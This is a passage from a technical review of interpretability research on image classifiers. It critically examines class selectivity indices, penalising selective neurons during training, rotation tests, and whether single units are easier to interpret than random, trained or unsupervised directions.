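| Rotated by 45 degrees, then shifted | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Units x and y, shifted | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ignoring scale, the 45-degree rotation gives the axes x + y and x − y. Cats and dogs have the same value on x + y, so its SI is 0. On x − y, dogs have the lowest value, which the shift moves to zero, so its SI is 1. The shift alone raises the mean SI from 0.33 to 1, and the rotation then halves it to 0.5. Someone who compared only the first two rows would see the mean rise from 0.33 to 0.5 and wrongly conclude that the rotation had uncovered hidden selectivity.

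That example has no scatter within a class, which makes the effect of the shift as large as it can be. With two classes and no scatter, any direction on which the class averages differ gets a shifted SI of 1. In real data, the lowest value for any image is usually well below the lowest class mean, so the effect is smaller, though it can still be large. The unit from the previous section averages 5.1 for cats and 4.9 for dogs, with an SI of 0.02. Suppose we have 5,000 images of each and normally distributed scatter. If the standard deviation is 0.01, the lowest value should be about 4.86, which gives a shifted SI of about 0.73. If the standard deviation is 1, the lowest value should be about 1.1, and the shifted SI is only about 0.03.

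So the shifted index is a different measure from the original. Ordinary SI ignores scatter completely, while shifted SI depends on it, which in itself is an improvement. But it depends on scatter only through the lowest image in the column, and that makes it unstable in two ways:

- **Sample size.** A larger sample tends to contain a lower minimum. A direction with a separation of 4 would have a shifted SI of about 0.47 on 100 images and 0.35 on 10,000.
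- **Outliers.** If one of those 10,000 images had a value 20 standard deviations below the dogs' average, the shifted SI would drop to 0.09, although the direction would separate the classes as well as before.

How much the shift matters in the actual networks depends on how far above zero the units' lowest activations are. Leavitt and Morcos plot the share of images that produce a non-zero activation in each unit, to check whether units trained to be more selective had stopped responding. In ResNet18, nearly all units respond to nearly all images. This is expected for averaged feature maps, since the average is zero only if every position in the map is zero.

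The plot suggests that the shift may well raise the SI of ResNet18's units, but doesn't prove it. A unit that responds to 99.9% of 10,000 images still has ten zeros, and one zero is enough for the shift to have no effect. A unit that never reaches zero might still come so close that the shift has little effect. Comparing each unit's lowest activation with its class means would show whether the shift raises its SI.

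### The missing controls

The simplest control would be to apply the shift to the units without any rotation, by setting W to the identity. The gap between unshifted and shifted units would measure the effect of the shift, and the gap between shifted units and shifted projections the effect of the rotation. This control would have been easy to add, since Leavitt and Morcos already subtract the minimum from single units in another experiment, where they use leaky ReLUs, which can produce negative activations.

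Repeating the whole procedure with class labels assigned to images at random would show how much selectivity arises by chance. The resulting SI would not be zero, because SI always takes the class with the highest mean, and some class has the highest mean even when the labels are meaningless. Their Tiny ImageNet test set has 50 images in each of 200 classes. With normally distributed scatter, a direction that carries no class information would have a shifted SI of about 0.05 on that set. For CIFAR10, with 1,000 test images in each of ten classes, the figure would be below 0.01. A value of 0.1 would therefore be about twice the chance level on Tiny ImageNet but more than ten times the chance level on CIFAR10.

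An untrained network would provide another baseline. Random layers can make classes easier to separate, as Alain and Bengio showed with probes. If the procedure found similar SI in an untrained network, there would be little reason to attribute the selectivity of the projections to training.

Repeating the search from several starting points would also help. If every run reached nearly the same mean SI, a poor local optimum would be less likely, though still possible.

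These gaps affect the absolute values more than comparisons between networks. If one network's projections score much lower than another's after the same search and the same shift, the score difference probably reflects a real difference between the two layers. The evidence is weaker if the networks also differ in how far their lowest projected values lie below the class means, or in how hard the search problem is. A difference in the shape of the distribution of projected values could then be mistaken for a difference in selectivity.

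### Comparison with Fisher's criterion

Fisher's criterion avoids most of these problems. Adding a constant to a column moves every class mean and every image by the same amount, so it changes neither the between-class nor the within-class scatter. No shift is needed, and no single image determines the result. The best direction solves an eigenvalue problem, so there is no risk of stopping at a local optimum.

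The criterion's successive directions also don't have to be perpendicular in the activation space, although their scatter within classes is uncorrelated. As a result, an invertible linear transformation of the layer leaves all the criterion's eigenvalues unchanged, so mixing the units unevenly in this way wouldn't reduce the selectivity it measures.

It still needs many images, and its best direction may not single out any one class. The two-class separation, d′, avoids the second problem.

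Leavitt and Morcos computed d′ as an alternative to SI elsewhere in the same paper. Across units, its rank correlation with SI was 0.83 in ResNet18 and 0.90 in ResNet20. But they used d′ only for single units and reported only SI for projections, where d′ would not have required the shift or the search that SI does.

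## When single neurons are trained to be unselective, does selectivity move to other directions?

Leavitt and Morcos penalised selective units during training. Earlier researchers had mostly tested whether such units matter by silencing them in trained networks, but if several units perform the same function, silencing one of them changes little, even when the function is important. A penalty during training can also show whether a network could have learned to do without selective units from the start, which silencing can't.

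The experiments date from 2020 and cover only small image classifiers, but they change selectivity directly instead of just measuring it.

### The penalty

Training a classifier normally minimises its cross-entropy, which is low when the network gives the correct class a high probability. Leavitt and Morcos added a second term:

loss = cross-entropy − α × (mean SI)

They computed the mean SI by averaging over the units in each layer and then over the layers. This order stops the deep layers, which have the most units, from dominating the mean. They left out the output layer because its units must be selective for the network to classify its inputs.

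A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. At α = −1, a mean SI of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss. For comparison, assigning equal probability to each of 200 classes gives a cross-entropy of ln 200, or about 5.3.

SI suits this purpose because it changes smoothly with the activations, so gradient descent can reduce it. Precision wouldn't work because it depends only on which images rank highest, and a tiny change in activation usually doesn't change the ranking.

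Leavitt and Morcos trained ResNet18 and ResNet50 on Tiny ImageNet, and ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR10. They repeated each setting 20 times with different random seeds. During training, they computed the penalty from only the current batch, which had about 20 images per class for ResNet18 and 26 for ResNet20. They computed the reported SI values on the whole test set.

### Accuracy with less selective units

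The networks needed much less selectivity than they normally learn:

| Network | Mean SI without penalty | Mean SI with penalty | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.22 | Rises from 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | about 0.09 | No change |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | 0.07 | Small but significant drop |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | about 0.01 | Drops by about 2% |
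| VGG16 | 0.35 | about 0.07 | Drops by 0.5% |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | 0.03 | Drops by about 1% |

A unit with an SI of 0.12 responds only 1.27 times as strongly to its preferred class as to the others, yet ResNet18 was as accurate at that level as without a penalty. Its accuracy was highest at α = −1, where the mean SI was 0.22, and began to suffer only once the mean SI fell below about 0.10. ResNet50 also gained more than 1% from a penalty.

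The gain in accuracy doesn't prove that selective units are harmful in themselves, because the selectivity penalty may reduce overfitting, as many kinds of penalty do. Networks can easily overfit Tiny ImageNet, which has only 500 training images per class. The evidence is stronger that accuracy doesn't depend on the usual level of selectivity.

The effect also varied with depth. In ResNet18, penalising selectivity in only the first three layers improved accuracy, while penalising it in only the last three raised accuracy by less than half a percent at best. In ResNet20, a penalty on the first three layers had little or no effect, and one on the last three reduced accuracy. Selectivity therefore seems to matter more near the output.

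Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network. ResNet18 lost accuracy even at α = 0.1, the smallest value tested, and fell to about 25% at α = 5. Leavitt and Morcos checked several other explanations for the loss. In ResNet20, the reward left many units permanently at zero, but replacing the ReLUs with leaky ReLUs revived all of these units and recovered little of the lost accuracy. Most units still responded to over 80% of the images at α = 0.7, where ResNet20 had already lost 5% of its accuracy, so most had not reached a high SI by responding to only a few images. Nearly all units changed their preferred class at least once during training, so the reward had not locked them into the first class they preferred.

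In a blog post about this research, Meta AI (2020) suggested that networks naturally learn as much selectivity as they can without hurting performance. This fits ResNet20 fairly well, but not ResNet18, which was more accurate with less selectivity than it normally learns.

### Cheap ways to satisfy the penalty

The penalty measures SI only along the units, so training might reduce it without making the layer as a whole any less selective. Suppose a layer has a pure cat detector and a pure dog detector. Cats produce the activations (1, 0) and dogs produce (0, 1), so both units have an SI of 1. Now replace the first unit with 60% of the cat detector plus 40% of the dog detector, and the second with the reverse:

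| | First unit, u | Second unit, v | 3u − 2v | 3v − 2u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Dogs | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| SI | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

The mean SI of the units has dropped from 1 to 0.2, but changing the next layer's weights can recover both detectors exactly. In general, if an invertible linear transformation M replaces the activations h with Mh, the next layer's weights V can be replaced with VM⁻¹, and VM⁻¹Mh = Vh. Leavitt and Morcos raised the possibility that their networks had learned a rotation or another such transformation, and tested it in two ways.

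A single layer usually can't compute the mixture above exactly, because the mixture requires applying the ReLU to the detectors' outputs before mixing them, and a layer applies the ReLU after its weighted sums. Training could still find an approximation or split the computation across two layers.

Training could also lower SI without mixing any units, by adding a constant to every activation. If a unit's mean response is 1 for its preferred class and 0.5 for the others, adding 2 to all its activations lowers its SI from 0.33 to 0.09, and the next layer can subtract the constant.

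Adding a constant to the units' outputs probably doesn't explain the whole drop in SI. The penalty also lowered the units' precision, which depends on which images activate a unit most, and a constant doesn't change that. Leavitt and Morcos got similar results when they trained networks with a penalty on the units' d′, which a constant can't affect either. But neither test rules out mixing between units.

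### The CCA check

Leavitt and Morcos first tested for mixing with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which compares two sets of activations recorded on the same images. CCA finds a weighted sum of the units in each layer so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The version they used combines the correlations into a single distance, giving more weight to the more important directions.

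The CCA distance between two layers is zero if one is an invertible affine transformation of the other, meaning that some reversible combination of rotating, stretching, mixing and adding constants turns the first into the second. If the penalty only caused such a transformation, the distance should be zero.

Two networks with different random seeds never match perfectly. Leavitt and Morcos therefore measured the distance between the two networks in each of the 190 possible pairs of the 20 networks they had trained with a given penalty. They compared these distances with those for the 400 pairs of one penalised and one unpenalised network. If the penalty only caused an affine transformation, the two sets of distances should be similar.

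The penalised networks were further from the unpenalised ones than from each other. This was true at every penalty strength in ResNet20 and at every strength except the weakest, α = −0.1, in ResNet18. The difference grew with penalty strength.

The baseline for this comparison is incomplete because it contains only penalised networks. If unpenalised networks vary more among themselves than penalised ones do, the distances between the two groups could exceed the baseline for that reason alone. Measuring the distances among unpenalised networks would complete the baseline. But the distances between the groups grow steadily with α, so the penalty probably did change the representation.

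But a changed representation can be just as selective as the original. Suppose a layer in one network has directions for class and brightness, and a layer in a second network has directions for class and texture. If these properties are unrelated in the images, CCA finds a correlation of 1 between the class directions and 0 between the other two. With equal weights, the distance would be 0.5, even though both layers encode class perfectly.

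CCA also can't show whether training with the penalty produced new selective directions that combine several units. It compares penalised networks with unpenalised ones, and the new directions need not resemble anything in the unpenalised networks. The result is therefore evidence against the penalised networks containing a rotated form of the usual representation, but they could still contain other selective directions.

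### The projection check

Searching for the most selective projections is a more direct test of this, since it doesn't need an unpenalised network for comparison. In both ResNet18 and ResNet20, the SI of the optimised projections fell as the penalty became stronger, although it stayed above the SI of the units. Leavitt and Morcos concluded that the penalty reduces selectivity in every basis, not only along the units.

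That conclusion is too strong, because the search measures average selectivity over a full set of perpendicular axes and can miss individual selective directions. Still, if the penalty had only moved the units' selectivity to another such set, the search should have recovered about the same amount at every penalty strength. Instead, it recovered less as the penalty grew stronger. Some selectivity therefore seems to have disappeared from the layer by this measure, though it's unclear how much.

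The exception was the last two convolutional layers, where the SI of the optimised projections was nearly the same at every penalty strength. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that being close to the output may protect these layers from the penalty.

An accurate ResNet needs directions in its last layer that separate each pair of classes, even if its individual units are unselective. The output layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the last layer's averaged feature maps, plus a constant. The cat score minus the dog score is therefore also a weighted sum plus a constant, and it is positive for every correctly classified cat and negative for every correctly classified dog.

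The individual units can be quite unselective at the same time. ResNet20 was only about 2% less accurate than normal at a mean SI of about 0.01. It has 19 convolutional layers, so even if all the remaining selectivity were in the last one, the mean SI there would be only about 0.21. A unit with that SI responds about 1.5 times as strongly to its preferred class as to the others. Inspecting those units one by one would reveal little about the ten classes, yet weighted sums of them separate the classes almost as well as in a normal network.

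A network trained without the penalty also has directions that separate the classes, because its output layer relies on weighted sums. The penalty reduces the selectivity of the units and leaves those directions in place, so it would be misleading to say that selectivity moved to them.

### Class information without selectivity

In the earlier layers, even the optimised projections became less selective, but accuracy stayed about the same or improved. SI therefore does not measure how much a layer encodes about the class.

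ResNet18 illustrates the problem. Its test set has 200 equally common classes, so naming an image's class takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits of information. By Fano's inequality, an accuracy of 51.57% requires at least about 2.9 bits. The network's accuracy was statistically the same at α = −3, so its output still had to carry roughly that much information about the class. Layers can lose information but not add it, so the earlier layers had to carry at least as much. Skip connections let information bypass layers within a block, but everything still has to pass through the activations at the end of each block. Yet the units' mean SI was only about a third of its usual value.

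A layer could carry this information through small but reliable differences between class means. In the published version of their paper, Leavitt and Morcos suggest that correlations between units may also help to separate the classes, as neuroscientists have found in brains.

A layer can even encode the class perfectly without a single selective direction. Suppose the activations (x, y) of two units are (0, 0) or (1, 1) for cats, equally often, and (0, 1) or (1, 0) for dogs, equally often. Both units average 0.5 for both classes, so every weighted sum has the same average for cats as for dogs, and the SI is zero in every direction. But the next layer can compute ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x), which is 0 for every cat and 1 for every dog.

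Real layers are unlikely to be this extreme, but early layers mostly detect features such as edges and textures, which occur in many classes. Later layers can combine these features nonlinearly into something specific to one class. A drop in projection SI in an early layer might therefore mean that the layer has lost class information, or only that no weighted sum of its neurons can extract it. One could distinguish these possibilities by training linear and nonlinear classifiers on the same layers of penalised and unpenalised networks and comparing their accuracy on new images. The nonlinear classifiers would matter most in the early layers, where linear ones could miss this information.

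### Robustness and dimensionality

Reducing selectivity has effects that ordinary test accuracy doesn't show. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness*, tested the same kinds of penalised networks on altered images. Some images had ordinary defects such as blur or noise. Others were adversarial, meaning an algorithm had slightly changed the pixels to cause a wrong answer.

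Less selective networks were more accurate on images with ordinary defects. On the damaged version of Tiny ImageNet, a penalty on selectivity raised ResNet18's accuracy by as much as 4%. The penalty also improves accuracy on clean images, so Leavitt and Morcos repeated the comparison after dividing each network's accuracy on damaged images by its accuracy on clean ones. The penalised networks still did better on 12 of the 15 kinds of damage for ResNet18, and on 15 of 19 for ResNet20.

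With adversarial images the result was the opposite, and the less selective networks were easier to fool. Their outputs also changed more in response to small changes in the input, which would explain why. Leavitt and Morcos found the same trade-off in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020). So selectivity can matter even when it makes little difference to accuracy on clean images.

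The robustness experiments give another reason to think that the penalty does more than rotate the representation. For each layer, Leavitt and Morcos used principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most, and counted how many it took to account for 90% of the variance. The count was higher in less selective networks, in roughly the first half of ResNet18 and throughout ResNet20. A rotation would leave the count unchanged, because it turns these directions without changing how much the activations vary along them. Stretching the space could change the count, however, so the increase doesn't rule out other linear transformations.

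Leavitt and Morcos interpret the higher dimensionality as a sign that class information is spread more widely across the network. That may be partly right, but the averages of ten classes differ along at most nine dimensions. If a layer of ResNet20 needs more than nine dimensions to account for 90% of its variance, the extra ones must reflect differences between images of the same class. A penalised layer might have more dimensions because it encodes more about pose or background, but no more about the class.

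### Selectivity early in training

*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) offers an explanation for why networks learn selective units even if they can do without them. Ranadive and colleagues, including Leavitt and Morcos, followed ResNet-50 through its training on the full 1,000-class ImageNet dataset. The mean SI rose sharply in all parts of the network during the first epoch (one pass through the training images). It then fell over the next few epochs in the early and middle parts of the network but stayed high in the last part.

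They then applied a strong penalty, α = −20, to the early and middle parts only. Applying it from the start of training reduced accuracy substantially, and the network did not recover within 60 epochs. When they introduced the same penalty after five epochs, accuracy was almost normal, and waiting just one epoch avoided most of the loss in accuracy. When they applied the penalty for the first four epochs and then removed it, the network caught up by about epoch 20.

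Their speculative explanation is that the selective units in a finished network are mostly left over from early training. They argue that a network with random initial weights is close to linear, so units throughout the network can learn crude class detectors together, and later layers can use the ones that form in earlier layers. In support of this, they found that the activations of early and late layers were much more similar in the first few epochs than afterwards, though this doesn't prove that the later layers used the early detectors.

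It's also possible that any strong interference in the first epoch would do harm. Rewarding selectivity during the first few epochs reduced accuracy too, which Ranadive and colleagues take to mean that networks naturally learn about the right amount of it. But if early training is fragile, pushing selectivity in either direction would also be expected to reduce accuracy. Applying a penalty of similar strength to a property unrelated to class would help separate these explanations.

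The results are consistent with the earlier experiments with weaker penalties. At α = −1, penalising ResNet-50 from the start made little difference. Leavitt and Morcos had found that much stronger penalties were damaging, and the newer experiments suggest that part of the damage came from applying them in the first epoch. Sparing the last part of the network may also have helped, because selectivity seems to matter most there.

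Ranadive and colleagues measured selectivity only in single units, so their experiments don't show whether other directions remained selective when the penalty began later. More recent work on which parts of an image classifier matter has examined other properties. For example, *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) cites the silencing experiments on selective units but tests whether large individual weights matter more than small ones. No one seems to have published a repeat of the CCA and projection checks on larger networks or on language models, so the main evidence on whether selectivity moves when a penalty removes it from the units comes from two small ResNets.

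## In vision models, are single neurons easier to interpret than random or learned directions?

The class selectivity index scores a unit against the labels of a classification task. Researchers who inspect units usually care more broadly about whether the images that activate a unit share a pattern people can recognise, such as fur, wheels or the colour green. We call a unit or direction interpretable if the images that activate it share such a pattern.

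Whether units are especially interpretable depends on what one compares them with, and it's easy to confuse three comparisons:

1. **Units and random directions.** Do units show clearer patterns than weighted sums with random weights? If they don't, there is little reason to inspect units in particular.
2. **Units and combinations trained on labels.** For a concept chosen in advance, such as "dog", does a weighted sum trained to detect it do better than the best unit?
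3. **Units and unsupervised features.** An algorithm can also search the activations for recurring patterns without any labels. Are the directions it finds clearer than the units?

Units could win the first comparison and lose the other two. In the convolutional networks that researchers have tested, this is mostly what happens.

### Random directions that look meaningful

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made the first comparison and found no difference in interpretability between single units and random directions. In both a network that reads handwritten digits and AlexNet, they searched held-out images for those that most activated a given unit, then for those whose activations had the largest projection onto a random weight vector.

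Both searches produced sets of similar images. One unit in the digit network responded most to 0s, 5s and 6s, which share a round lower stroke. One random direction responded most to 2s with a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that units are no better than random directions for studying a layer, and that the layer's whole activation space contains the meaning.

The only evidence for this was visual inspection by the researchers, who knew which sets of images came from units and wrote the descriptions after looking at them. They didn't ask independent raters or count how often a set had a clear theme. A viewer can nearly always find some stroke that most of ten handwritten digits share.

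If a layer places similar images close together, even random directions should often have coherent top images. Images with nearly the same activations have nearly the same value along every direction, so the highest values will often come from one group of similar images. Coherent top images are then evidence that the layer organises images well, but not that the direction has a meaning of its own. They also reveal little about the rest of the direction's range, as AlexNet's supposed butterfly detector showed.

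### Scoring units against labelled concepts

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced visual inspection with a score. It introduced Broden, a dataset of over 60,000 images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, object parts, objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, so one can check whether a unit responds to the right part of an image.

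The score works as follows:

1. Record the unit's feature map for every image, and find the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
2. Enlarge each map to the size of the image and mark the pixels where the activation is above the threshold. Call the marked area M.
3. For each concept, call the labelled area L and compute the intersection over union, IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|, where both sums run over the images.
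4. If the unit's highest IoU is above 0.04, count the unit as a detector for that concept.

Bau and colleagues score a layer by its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts for which the layer has a detector.

The 0.04 threshold is lenient for small concepts and strict for large ones. If a concept covers 0.5% of the pixels and the unit marks the same share, an IoU of 0.04 means that only about one marked pixel in 13 shows the concept, though that is still about 15 times the chance rate. If a concept covers 20% of the pixels, a unit that marks 0.5% of them can't score above 0.025, even if every marked pixel shows the concept. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

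They also checked the labels with human raters, using an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene. In conv5, its last convolutional layer, raters found 194 of the 256 units interpretable. The raters accepted the automatic label for 71% of these units, compared with 91% for a description written by a person. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because Broden has few names for simple visual patterns. In an extended version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) sort the 194 units into 114 for objects, 23 for textures, 21 for scenes, 16 for parts, 12 for colours and 8 for materials.

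### The rotation test

Bau and colleagues found 80% fewer unique detectors in conv5 of the scene network after rotating the layer's axes. They multiplied the layer's activations f(x) by a random 256 × 256 orthogonal matrix Q and scored the 256 new axes in the same way as the units. If any direction were as meaningful as a unit, the rotation should have left about as many detectors as before, though perhaps for different concepts.

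They also applied partial rotations, Qᵅ, with α between 0 and 1. A rotation in 256 dimensions acts within 128 mutually perpendicular planes, turning each by its own angle. Qᵅ multiplies those angles by α, so the axes are the original units at α = 0 and fully rotated at α = 1. The number of detectors fell as the rotation increased.

The rotated layer is exactly as useful to the network as the original, because later layers can undo the rotation by first multiplying by Qᵀ, just as they can undo other invertible mixtures of units. A linear probe also works equally well, since the weights Qw give the same result on the rotated layer as w gives on the original. The rotation therefore removes no information and changes only which directions lie along the axes.

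The detectors disappear because each new axis mixes all 256 units, with weights of about 1/16 in magnitude. Suppose one unit detects lamps. If all the units vary independently with equal variance, the lamp unit contributes on average 1/256 of the variance on a new axis. The strongest activations on that axis mostly come from chance combinations of other units. The lamp direction still exists, but it is a weighted sum of the new axes, so checking the axes one at a time can't find it.

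This test is much more demanding than looking at a handful of images. Each conv5 map in AlexNet has 13 × 13 positions, so 0.5% of all positions in Broden is about 50,000 per unit. A random direction's top ten images can be similar even when the next several thousand are unrelated. The score misses any pattern without a label in Broden, and random directions might respond to some unlabelled patterns that people would recognise. The result also covers only one layer of one network. But it is far better evidence than the visual inspection from 2013, and it contradicts the claim that units are no better than random directions.

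How much easier single neurons are to interpret than other directions seems to depend on the training method. When Bau and colleagues added batch normalization to the scene network, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%, but the number of detectors fell considerably. They suspect that rescaling the activations makes it easier for training to rotate the axes. This fits the earlier finding by Morcos and colleagues that batch normalization makes feature maps less class-selective but more informative about class.

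### Combinations trained on labels

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, also used Broden, but compared the best single unit for each concept with a weighted sum of all the units in the layer. They call the units filters, and mainly studied an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They set two tasks:

- **Segmentation.** Mark the pixels that show the concept. For 682 concepts, they turned each filter's activation into an on/off value with the same 0.5% threshold, and trained one weight per filter. The score is again IoU.
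- **Classification.** Decide whether the concept appears anywhere in the image. For 1,189 concepts, they trained one weight per filter on the averaged feature maps, plus a constant. They measured accuracy on equal numbers of images with and without the concept, so guessing gives 50%.

They chose the best filter and trained the weights on one set of images, and scored both on another. The table gives the percentage of concepts for which the weighted sum did at least as well as the best single filter:

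| Layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| conv2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| conv3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| conv4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| conv5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

A single filter is a special case of a weighted sum, so some advantage was inevitable. The size of the advantage is more informative. Fong and Vedaldi found improvements of up to four times for colours, which one might expect a single filter to detect easily. Across networks, the improvement was two to four times in those trained on human labels and five to six times in self-supervised ones, which learn from tasks such as tracking objects in videos. (These factors must refer to segmentation, because classification accuracy can't even double if it starts at 50%.)

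Most concepts are spread over more than one filter but far fewer than all of them. Fong and Vedaldi tested this by keeping only the conv5 filters with the largest weights in each weighted sum and retraining the weights on those alone. Classification stopped improving at about 15 of the 256 filters for scenes and by 50 for most other categories. Segmentation performance peaked at 8 filters for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

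The weighted sums failed mostly where there was too little data. In conv5, they classified 133 concepts less accurately than the best filter did, and 103 of these concepts had no more than 20 positive training images. They also did poorly at segmenting very small objects. These failures reflect the difficulty of estimating 256 weights more than how the layer represents the concepts.

Filters also responded to more than one concept. Filter 66 in conv5 responded to the torsos of sheep, cows and horses. In conv1, about 15% of the filters were the best filter for at least 20 concepts in the segmentation task. But conv1 has only 64 filters, so with 682 concepts a filter must be the best for 10.7 concepts on average, regardless of how the network represents them.

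Fong and Vedaldi argue that a layer must spread some concepts over several filters because it has fewer filters than concepts to represent. If so, adding units should produce more detectors. Bau and colleagues had already tried this by widening conv5 from 256 to 768 units in an AlexNet that they also modified in other ways. The wider network had many more unique detectors, although its accuracy was half a percentage point lower. Widening the layer further to 1,024 or 2,048 units produced detectors for few additional concepts. A shortage of units may therefore explain some of the spreading, but probably not all of it.

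### Why units can beat random directions and still lose

The results of the rotation test and Net2Vec are compatible because they involve different kinds of combinations. Single units did better than combinations with random weights in the rotation test, but worse than combinations with weights trained for each concept in Net2Vec.

Suppose the best direction for "dog" in a layer of 256 units has length 1, with a weight of 0.8 on one unit and small weights on twenty others. The axis of that main unit is about 37 degrees from the best direction. A random direction is typically about 86 degrees from it, and even the closest of 256 randomly rotated axes would be about 80 degrees away. The main unit is therefore a much better dog detector than any of the rotated axes, but not as good as the best direction.

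In conv5, Fong and Vedaldi found a significant correlation, for 82% of the concepts, between how well each filter segmented the concept alone and how much positive weight it had in the combination. The trained directions therefore tend to give more weight to filters that work well individually.

No rotation could give every concept its own axis either, because the axes of a rotated layer are always 90 degrees apart. The conv5 segmentation weights for "dog" and "cat" are only 36 degrees apart (a cosine similarity of 0.81).

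### Features found without labels

A weighted sum trained to detect dogs doesn't show that the network treats dogs as a category, because the researcher chose the category. Unsupervised methods avoid this problem by looking for structure in the activations. Many researchers use them because they suspect superposition, in which a layer uses overlapping directions to represent more features than it has units. Each unit would then respond to several features, which the right directions might separate.

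In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) used K-means, an algorithm that sorts data into clusters, on the activations of 256 units in an early layer of ResNet50. They treated the centre of each cluster as a direction. To score a direction, they took the five images with the highest projection onto it and averaged the visual similarity between them, as measured by another neural network. The cluster directions scored higher than both the single units and the directions from four other unsupervised methods.

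Klindt and colleagues checked the underlying similarity measure against human judgements that Zimmermann and colleagues collected. It predicted people's choices moderately well in the early layers of ResNet50, with an AUC of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It did less well in later layers, so they limited the analysis to an early layer.

They also found the same kind of gap in untrained networks, so at least part of the advantage must come from the images, the architecture or the method rather than from what the network learned. K-means may benefit from the same effect as the random directions tested in 2013, because it groups images with similar activations, and sets of similar images score higher.

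Another of their experiments is harder to explain this way because it involves no clustering. They rescaled each unit to the same mean and variance, then added the activations of every pair of units. Most sums were less interpretable than the more interpretable unit of the pair, but a good fraction were more interpretable. Units that were already interpretable had the least to gain. This would make sense if some units lie close to a meaningful direction and others lie between several.

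*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compared units with unsupervised features in experiments with 481 people. In each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit or feature and nine that barely activated it. They then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine, so guessing would be right half the time.

The features came from non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates the activation matrix A as ZDᵀ, with no negative entries in Z or D. Each column of D is a direction, and Z gives the strength of each direction in each image. For each of 80 units per network, Colin and colleagues took the 300 images that activated it most and factored the whole layer's activations on those images into ten features. They kept the feature that was most often the strongest and compared it with the original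 unit.

| Network | Low-activation images | Correct with units | Correct with features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Any category | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50 | Matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | Matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Matching the categories limits a shortcut. Without matching, if a unit responds to scales, the nine strongest images might all show fish and the nine weakest might all show dogs, so participants could pick the new image of a fish without noticing the scales. In the matched experiments, the low-activation images came from the same or related categories. Matching widened the features' advantage in ResNet50 from 4.7 to 8.9 percentage points, so the shortcut probably doesn't explain that advantage, although Colin and colleagues say that matching only partly removed the shortcut.

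Units did reasonably well in all three experiments, with participants choosing correctly more than three times out of four. Features became clearer in deeper layers of both networks, but units showed no significant trend of this kind. Inspecting single units may therefore miss the most in deeper layers, where networks represent the most complex patterns.

Colin and colleagues also measured how closely each feature aligned with a single unit, on a scale from 0 (spread evenly over all units) to 1 (a single unit). The average was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16. In a layer of 256 units, a feature spread evenly over 100 units would score 0.40 and one spread evenly over about 86 would score 0.45, so the typical feature was far from aligned with any single unit.

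This difference affects comparisons between networks. The two networks' units were about equally interpretable, but ResNet50's features were easier to interpret than the other network's. Colin and colleagues take this, together with ResNet50's lower alignment score, as a sign that it has more superposition. That's possible, but low alignment isn't enough to show it, because rotating a layer would also spread every feature over many units without adding any features.

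### Newer tests on vision transformers

Vision researchers now often use vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them together. Recent studies of these models mostly test unsupervised features and omit single neurons. These studies have also found problems with the earlier tests.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the two-image choice task. They replaced the nine images that activate a unit most strongly with images from the middle of its range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Accuracy should have dropped to chance (50%), but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. Participants could apparently often rule out the wrong image using only the low-activation examples.

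Zimmermann and colleagues had reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32 on the original task. ResNet-50 is 23 points above its own baseline and ViT-B/32 is about 26 above its own, which reverses the ranking. The earlier comparison of units and features used much the same task, so its results may also depend on baselines. Matching the categories should reduce the problem, but the baselines for both units and features would have to be measured to know how large the gap between them is.

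The newer study therefore used tasks that had no wrong image for participants to eliminate. Its features came from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained to represent a layer's activations using a few active features from a large learned set. Participants saw images that strongly activated a feature, with heatmaps showing where it was active. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image or described the feature in words. The analysis covers 377 participants and six vision transformers.

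On the clicking task, where chance is 50, the median score ranged from 71 for DINOv2 to 86 for a standard transformer trained on labels, so people could usually locate what the features responded to. But participants were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, which had the lowest clicking score. A set of images can seem clear to people who have misunderstood what the images share, which is a good reason to distrust visual inspection, including that of Szegedy and colleagues.

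Colin and colleagues also found no correlation between a model's interpretability and its performance on other tasks. The rotation test had already shown that interpretability can change while performance stays the same.

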